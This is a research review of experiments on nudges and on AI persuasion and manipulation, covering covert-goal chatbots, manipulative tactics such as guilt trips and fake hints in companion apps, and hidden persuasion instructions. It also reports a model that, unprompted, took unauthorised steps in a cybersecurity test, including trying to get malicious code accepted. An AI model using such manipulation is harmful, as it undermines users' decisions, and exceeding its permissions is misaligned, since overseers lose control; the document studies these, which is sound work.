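In an experiment published in 2018 and again as a chapter of Bruns's thesis, *Environmental Policy* (2019), Hendrik Bruns and four colleagues gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and invited them to donate some of it to a fund that buys and retires carbon permits. Students who saw no default gave €1.82 on average, while those who saw a default of €8 gave €2.95. The average was €3.04 when students were also told that the default "might have an influence on your decision", €2.92 when they were told instead that it was meant to encourage higher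 donations, and €2.85 when they were told both. None of these messages made students noticeably angrier or more inclined to feel that the default threatened their freedom.

This is good evidence that disclosure doesn't eliminate the default's effect, but weaker evidence that it doesn't reduce it. Bruns calculated that the comparison between the plain default and the one with a warning about its influence had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a difference of €1.15. That is about the size of the default's whole effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of half. The other two messages each went to only about 40 students.

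*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. Two methods of correcting for publication bias removed this advantage, while a third made it larger. The advantage also disappeared among studies that included a group without any nudge.

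*Transparent by choice* (2022) reports that people comply more when whoever set a default volunteers its purpose, but openness may not be the reason. Michaelsen points out that many of these experiments nudge people to do unpaid work for the researchers, who also decide whether to approve their paid work. A message explaining the default can then sound like a request from an employer. Defaults also account for 88 per cent of the results that Bruns and colleagues pooled, and only two came from field experiments, both about food.

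Disclosure did weaken some nudges. In one experiment Michaelsen lists, it reduced the share of participants who gave away part of a small bonus from 62 to 50 per cent. In others, it weakened a default that added luxury features to an apartment and a message that encouraged people to choose a riskier lottery. He speculates that disclosure matters more when a nudge conflicts with people's values and interests. The luxury features and the lottery seem to fit this idea, though a few exceptions among so many experiments could also be due to chance. If he is right, experiments with worthy causes are a poor guide to how disclosure would affect a company's attempts to exploit its customers.

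### Whether a disclosed default can still be manipulative

Suppose a woman reads and understands the warning on her form, but still declines dialysis because that answer was already ticked. Her neighbour declines for the same reason on a form without a warning. If manipulation is hidden influence, the form may have manipulated the neighbour but not the woman. Yet both were influenced in the same way, perhaps because it is easy to leave a ticked box alone. A critic can conclude that any fault lies in exploiting this tendency, and that hiding the influence at most makes the fault worse.

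The experiments alone don't prove the critic right, because the hidden-influence definition doesn't imply that an influence must stop working once people know about it. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can use defaults openly and so avoid the charge of trickery, which is nearly the opposite of the critic's conclusion. The results count against Bovens's prediction, but they count against the definition only if a disclosed default is still manipulative, which is a judgment about the concept of manipulation.

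A defender of the definition can also question whether disclosure made people aware of the influence. In two studies that Michaelsen cites, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option by themselves, and almost 60 per cent did when a message pointed it out. In several others, about half or fewer correctly answered simple multiple-choice questions testing their understanding. The default's effect might therefore have persisted mainly among people who never took in the message, although the few studies that checked suggest that aware people behave much like the rest.

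This reply doesn't fit the definition very well, because someone who skips a clear notice at the top of a form could easily have become aware of the influence. The reply works better for notices that are hard to understand.

A better reply is that people can know about a default without knowing how it affects them. After reading the warning, the woman still doesn't know whether the ticked box changed her answer, or what she would have chosen on a blank form, so in that sense the influence is hidden from her. But by this standard almost all influence is hidden, since hardly anyone knows how much a speaker's pleasant voice added to a good argument. The defender needs a less demanding standard, such as Michaelsen's suggestion that people should know that a nudge is present and what it is meant to get them to do. By that standard, a default with a clear notice isn't manipulation, however well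 it works. That seems acceptable for a donation form.

It is harder to accept for a guilt trip. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a randomised study in which all participants talk to the same manipulative AI agent, but only some see its tactics labelled. Suppose a label correctly identifies a guilt trip and the user gives in anyway, as Janice gave in to her father. The user knows that the agent is trying to influence her, how, and for what purpose. The definition implies that the agent is no longer manipulating her, but most people would probably say it still is.

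## Controlled experiments on influence by AI

Before an experiment can show whether an AI manipulates people, the researchers have to decide what counts as manipulation, and whether failed attempts count too. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, proposed a definition that Google DeepMind later built a test around. They use "persuasion" broadly and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to influence people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to influence them

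1. by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, and
2. in ways likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

This definition requires neither intention nor secrecy, so it can cover software and open guilt trips. But some objections to the idea that manipulation bypasses or subverts reasoning also apply to it. Applying the second condition requires knowing when someone is deciding badly, which was already hard to say in Ms Jackson's case. The definition also seems to miss pressure that involves no mistake, such as when Tonya correctly weighs a threat to sulk. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence that exercise is healthy and also shames clients about their bodies.

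They also distinguish harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome. A guilt trip may be disrespectful even if it fails. Honest advice can also end badly, for example if someone gives a parent good reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal and neither of them knows about the child's allergy. Experimenters can therefore measure what the AI does separately from what happens to the people it talks to.

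### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first gave their opinion of a public policy, said how they would split a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

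About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five turns to the model, which always had the covert goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics on half of these people and, for the other half, not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. One cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The other meant giving up some of a small bonus, for example to donate to a campaign group or to try the supplement.

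To measure how the model tried to influence people, Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, maligning other people, false promises, pressure to conform, and making people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses when it was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had a covert goal but no such instructions.

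The table shows where the groups that talked to the model differed significantly from the group that read the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion became stronger | More often with AI | More often with AI, especially when told to manipulate | Less often with AI not told to manipulate |
| Opinion moved to the other side | More often with AI | More often with AI | More often with AI told to manipulate |
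| Free action | More often with AI | No difference | No difference |
| Action that cost money | No difference | More often with AI | No difference |

The model's effects on belief and behaviour often differed. In the policy experiments, it got more people to sign a petition but not to donate, and in the health experiments, it changed some people's beliefs but had no detectable effect on behaviour. Results also varied by country. Indian participants were less likely than others to become more confident in their opinions about policy and health, but more likely to act on them.

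The tactics weren't reliably associated with success either. In the policy experiments, the model used them more than three times as often when told to, but was no more effective. The model was less likely to sway people in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so the results don't show that such appeals backfire.

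Honest arguments, rather than manipulation, may have caused some of the changes in the table, so Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive" efficacy. They suggest, for instance, that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. The cards also seem to have been unusually convincing in the health experiments, which would make the model look weak by comparison.

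Another problem with counting tactics is that making someone feel guilty needn't be manipulative if the guilt is warranted, as Barnhill's case of the embezzled money suggests. A judge that looks for appeals to guilt or fear must therefore decide whether those feelings are warranted. For a public policy, the answer depends on what the policy would do.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* puts more emphasis on manipulation being hidden, defining it as covert influence towards hidden objectives, often by exploiting people's biases and emotional vulnerabilities. Its 233 participants each considered three hypothetical problems, which were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might have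 a low price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. A harmful way to handle the conflict might be to take all the blame.

Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One version tried to help them. Another had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering someone to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the good one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people's choices changed for the worse or for the better.

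| Adviser | Purchases: worse | Purchases: better | Emotional problems: worse | Emotional problems: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent instead of 28.3 for the neutral adviser on purchases, and 62.3 instead of 61.4 for the adviser with only a hidden aim. The gap between the two advisers is large with either set of figures. But a change for the worse includes switching from one harmful option to another, so some of the people counted had already chosen badly before the conversation.

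The list of tactics made almost no difference to these shares. This fits the DeepMind result, though the adviser without the list was also told to reason about each user's vulnerabilities, and may have found similar tactics by itself. The researchers classified the third adviser's tactics and found that it most often made the user feel good and rarely used guilt trips. Pleasant conversation is not obviously manipulative, so the case for calling this adviser manipulative depends largely on its hidden aim.

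The experiment doesn't show how much hiding the aim contributed, because the neutral adviser differed from the others in both its aim and what it concealed. A useful comparison would have been an adviser that said at the start that it earned points for selling the worse tracker.

In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) about a more recent experiment, Joshua Greubel says that biased AI recommendations can put off even investors who would have chosen the best option by themselves. His co-author Fabian Herweg concludes that disclosing the use of AI is not enough, and that the system's objectives and the economic interests behind it matter most. However, disclosing that an adviser is an AI does not tell people whom it works for.

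### What makes political arguments persuasive

The largest experiments measure how far people's opinions move, which is persuasion in the broad sense that communication scholars use. They don't try to identify manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models argued for a given position, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

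The table shows how much various changes added to the models' effect, in points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, developers' own models | 0.6 |
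| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 earlier conversations and their effects on people's opinions. At each turn of a new conversation, another model wrote at least a dozen possible replies, and the first model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

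This is close to behavioural engineering, except that it targets opinions rather than actions. On Klenk's view it would be manipulative even if every reply were true, because the system picks replies for their effect and not because they reveal reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition depends on what the replies contain, so the method would not by itself count as manipulative.

The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most effective of eight prompts. It moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some prompts based on psychological theory did worse than the plain one, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

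Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an accuracy of 62 per cent when instructed to use facts and 78 per cent with other prompts. They estimated that a system designed to be as persuasive as possible would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

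The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. This matters for definitions of manipulation that depend on intent, because choosing false claims for their effect is much like lying, while making more mistakes when producing claims faster is closer to carelessness. The listener ends up misinformed in both cases, and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition could cover both, since it mentions misrepresentation but not intent.

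### AI against expert persuaders

Earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders gave mixed results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI about as persuasive as people on average. More recent models do much better. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reviews two years of the institute's research, with over 80,000 participants, and finds that AI can out-persuade human experts in short text conversations.

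In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 to 8.2 points more than four groups of humans did. Random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Eight hours of coaching after that, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, did not significantly improve their results.

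The AI's main advantage was how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

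Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuasion, unlike manipulation, gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. But people probably can't inspect 37 claims well in a quarter of an hour, since they could look up any one of them but hardly all.

Whether such a conversation is rational persuasion depends partly on why more claims work better. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the last explanation is right, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut, and by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition it may be manipulating people even when all its claims are true. But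 using the shortcut isn't always a mistake, since a position with many good arguments is often stronger. The shortcut fails when the speaker can produce a long list for either side, as these models can.

### From opinions to actions

Dense information works less well for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

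The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and getting them to agree to increasingly large commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. These effects fall within a fairly narrow range, so the choice of strategy mattered less than having the conversation.

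Some of these strategies are harder than arguments to classify as manipulative or not. Helping someone plan when to sign a petition she already supports seems harmless, and may even help her do what she wants. Asking for small commitments and then larger ones is more suspicious if it works because people dislike seeming inconsistent. The experiments show that both strategies get signatures, but not whether either is manipulative.

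Information can still help if it is about the action itself. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and to explain what a donation achieves. Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore seems much better suited to prompting immediate action than to changing opinions over the long term.

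### How much personal data adds

Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 political experiments, although people who worry about AI's precision often imagine a message built around one person's weaknesses. The researchers tested three methods. They gave models a participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it, trained models on conversations labelled with such information and nine facts about each person, such as age and party, or used the same information to choose the most persuasive reply. No method added more than one point in any experiment, and the average gain was 0.43 points. That average is less than a fifth of what the instruction to use facts and evidence added, and about what one or two extra claims would be expected to add.

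The results for human persuaders support the same conclusion. For most of their conversations in the 2026 study, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

However, the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation, in which the AI can already respond to what someone says. If a woman explains that she opposes a new railway because of the noise, the model can talk about noise without knowing her age or party. This kind of fitting may account for some of the advantage of conversations over fixed messages, although conversations also contain more information and take more time. A profile may add more to a fixed message, which can't adapt to a reply. This may help to explain why other researchers have found larger effects. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024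 study by Matz and others in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones.

The profiles in the political experiments also contained little information. No controlled experiment has tested what a company could do with ten years of someone's purchases, messages and sleep records. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, all three advisers, including the neutral one, knew the participants' personality traits, so the large effect of the hidden aim can't be attributed to personalisation.

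Precision might matter more for choosing whom to influence than what to say to them. In the petition experiments, the effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effects on opinion among people who didn't. A campaign that wanted signatures could use personal data to find its supporters and then send them all the same chatbot. Similarly, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to be steered into bad purchases, so a dishonest seller could gain by finding them even if it never changed its pitch. The models in Williams and colleagues' simulations did something like this when they singled out the vulnerable 2 per cent.

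The current evidence therefore counts against the claim that AI persuades mainly by tailoring its arguments to each person, at least in politics. It provides much less information about whether a company can profit from choosing whom to approach, when, and with what offer.

### What paid conversations leave out

Nearly all of these participants were paid, and in most cases the researchers chose the topic. In the 2026 political experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot, and those who did might already be interested in the subject. The experiments estimate the effect of a conversation on people who engage with it, so they can't show how many people would engage. Tadepalli argues that the large effects in these studies have not carried over to the real world.

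The people in these experiments also heard from only one side at a time. If a voter heard from two campaigns with equally good models, their effects could largely cancel out, or the first to reach her might have an advantage. An experiment with one persuader can't distinguish these possibilities.

The stakes were also low. Ethics rules stop researchers from tricking people into ruinous investments, so they use fictitious funds, small bonuses and hypothetical purchases. People might be more careful with their savings than with a bonus of £1. They might also be easier to manipulate when they are frightened or desperate, and *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* excluded people with reported physical or mental illnesses to protect them.

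The researchers also told the models what to aim for, so the results are much better evidence of what AI can do on instruction than of how often it tries to influence people unprompted. Models do sometimes try this without being told to. The AI Security Institute describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model that was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised steps, including trying to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

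A single conversation also can't reveal effects that build up over months. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, Gausen (2025) described longer studies of AI companions in which people came to seek the AI's company more but enjoy it less. People became most attached to companions that acted moderately eager for a relationship. A user might rate every conversation as harmless and still have good reason to complain about the habit.

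## Evidence from deployed systems and field experiments

In nearly all the controlled experiments, people talked to an AI about a subject the researchers had picked. A company that tried to change its users' politics through an ordinary chatbot would have to wait for a suitable subject to come up, or raise one uninvited and risk annoying them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

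### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with most of the features of ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when participants had got used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about an unrelated topic.

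The hidden instruction told the chatbot to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, explain what a basic income is, and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no opportunity arose, the chatbot was not to mention basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
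| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The effect of the hidden persuasion is only just distinguishable from zero, and the shift of one percentage point on the yes-or-no question can't be distinguished from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks also detected no effect.

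One reason is that participants encountered very little persuasion. Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the hidden-persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned. Only 44 per cent had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might well encounter less persuasion.

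Rarity only partly explains why the hidden persuasion had so little effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the opinions of the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak form of persuasion.

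The tenfold difference in the table is also somewhat biased against the hidden persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the chatbot's remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of that survey, the effect was 0.099, although these people may differ from the others in other ways. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

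An earlier test on the same service suggests that secrecy was not the reason the persuasion was weak. Researchers paid participants to discuss social media's effects on mental health with a chatbot. Some participants got a balanced chatbot, and the others got one with a hidden instruction to defend social media's effects. The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had nearly disappeared by the end of the main experiment. Covert persuasion can therefore work fairly well once people are already discussing the relevant subject. This is unusual in politics but normal in shopping, where users raise the subject themselves, for example by asking which phone to buy.

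### What one economic policy can show

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy issue to persuade people on. Few Americans have firm views about it, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations. On their service, money and work came up in 4.5 per cent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. They also cite an Anthropic analysis that found about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. A similar hidden instruction about a more divisive issue would probably have had even less effect.

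Simon had argued a few months earlier that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the laboratory results might suggest.

The experiment is weaker evidence about a more determined company, which could train its model to be persuasive instead of adding a paragraph of instructions, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. Participants may also have been on guard because they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. An average can also hide effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a large field experiment in which a social media campaign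 had no average effect but affected whether specific groups voted. Velez and colleagues compared 17 subgroups and found few clear differences, but a company with more data could examine much narrower subgroups.

Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated the service as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. These reactions might deter a company, since stronger persuasion would be easier to notice. They also complicate the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because people can sense that a chatbot is pushing them without knowing what it is pushing them towards.

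### Facebook's experiments on millions of users

Getting someone to act once may not require changing their mind. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message that encouraged them to vote, linked to polling-place information, and displayed the faces of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 others saw the message without the faces, and about 613,000 saw no message. For *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these users.

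The message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the message without faces had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message with faces produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' influence on their close friends. Both totals are uncertain, because the confidence interval for the direct effect runs from almost zero to about 0.7 points, and the larger total depends on tracing small effects through a network of friends. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election again raised turnout significantly.

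The faces gave users true information about their friends, but little reason to vote. They may have worked as mild peer pressure, or made voting seem like something to join in with. The result resembles the petition experiment, in which information about the issue was the least effective way for an AI to get signatures. The message was open and favoured no party. But if Facebook had shown it only to one party's supporters, it could have helped that party without changing anyone's political opinions, and no user could have detected this from her own screen.

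Facebook was less open about its emotional-contagion experiment of January 2012, which opens Sunstein's book. According to Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), each post with the targeted emotion had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being left out of any given viewing of the feed. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week, so nobody could have noticed the change in one person.

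Kramer and his colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network, but they counted words and did not measure how anyone felt. People may partly have been matching the tone of what they read. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3 per cent fewer words overall. This effect was larger but has received less attention, and it was probably the more useful finding for a company that depends on people posting.

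The experiment caused a scandal mainly because nobody had asked the users for permission, an objection that would apply even if the experiment had had no effect. Facebook relied on the data policy that people accept when they open an account. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the American rules for research on human subjects. Verma, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, defended the journal's decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Kramer and his colleagues argued that tiny effects matter when they occur across hundreds of millions of people, which raises a separate moral question about scale.

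### Adverts matched to personality

Neither Facebook experiment tailored its intervention to anyone's personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, claimed that such tailoring works in real advertising. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by the pages and topics they had "Liked". For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" extraverted.

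Matz and colleagues ran three campaigns. In the first two, people saw adverts that either matched or didn't match their presumed personality. The third promoted a game to an audience that was introverted on average, using either the company's standard advert, which promised "intense action", or one that suggested winding down with a puzzle after a hard day. The table gives purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the study's figures.

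| Product | People reached | Matched advert | Other advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 374 | 324 |

The matched beauty adverts produced about 50 per cent more purchases, which could be worth a lot to a retailer but amounts to about five more per 100,000 people. They got no more clicks than the others, and the crossword result came mostly from people who prefer the familiar to the new. The method was also much less precise than the phrase "psychological targeting" suggests, because it sorted people by a single Like. Matz and colleagues reasonably point out that a fuller profile might work better, though they didn't test one.

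A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the audiences and the adverts, but Facebook's system selected which members of each audience saw them. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that platforms show different adverts to different users based on what the adverts contain. Suppose the system sends a lively beauty advert to younger extraverts and a quiet one to older extraverts. If the lively advert sells more, the reason could be that it suits extraverts, or that younger women buy more of these products. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age, but they couldn't adjust for all the data the platform had. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a more recent field study, also reports signs that Meta's advertising system did not distribute the study's adverts at random.

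This criticism weakens the claim that matching adverts to personality causes people to buy, but it is not very reassuring about advertising, because a platform that gets better results by learning who responds to which advert doesn't need a theory of personality. The seller makes the sale whether the advert persuaded the buyer or the system found someone who was already likely to buy. The difference matters for judging manipulation, because finding a likely buyer doesn't by itself influence that person.

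Telling people that they are being targeted may not help much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a pilot with 565 people in which a pop-up warning did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of political adverts matched to personality.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer conversations with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers sent 1,200 farewells, 200 to each of six popular apps, each after a short conversation. They call these "real farewells" in the abstract, but GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations, and the researchers picked each goodbye from a prepared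 list.

Five of the apps replied with what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 cases. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, gave no such replies. The tactics included suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, implying that the companion would suffer, hinting at something interesting to come, and describing the companion physically holding the user back.

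Some of these classifications are debatable. The most common tactic was to make the user feel that she was leaving too early, and a human friend can say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. On some apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some users might want a possessive character. But it is harder to excuse a companion that ignores the goodbye, or that says it exists only for the user and begs her to stay.

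De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people talk to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied neutrally or used one of five tactics, and people could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

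| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "Leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Companion will suffer | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

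All five tactics kept people longer, but not through enjoyment. The hint made people curious, and several of the other tactics made them angry enough to write back. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. About three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40 per cent were polite about it.

The hint is the most worrying tactic because it kept people longest without making them noticeably more inclined to abandon the app. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't seem to blame the company for it. Market pressure might therefore discourage the pleading and the restraint but not the hint. The hint was also a kind of trick, at least in the experiment. The chatbot sent everyone in that group the same prepared line, so it had nothing particular to tell them.

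These experiments can't show how much the apps' replies prolong real use, because the participants were new to the chatbot and had no attachment to it. Regular users might care more about hurting its feelings, or might learn to ignore it. The researchers found no difference between people who had talked for 5 minutes and those who had talked for 15, but neither is comparable to a year of use. Many users also leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked, people said goodbye in only 12 to 23 per cent, though they did so more often in long conversations.

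### Secret bots on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there over about four months. The bots also invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

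The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and called it unauthorised. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said it was investigating and that the results would not be published.

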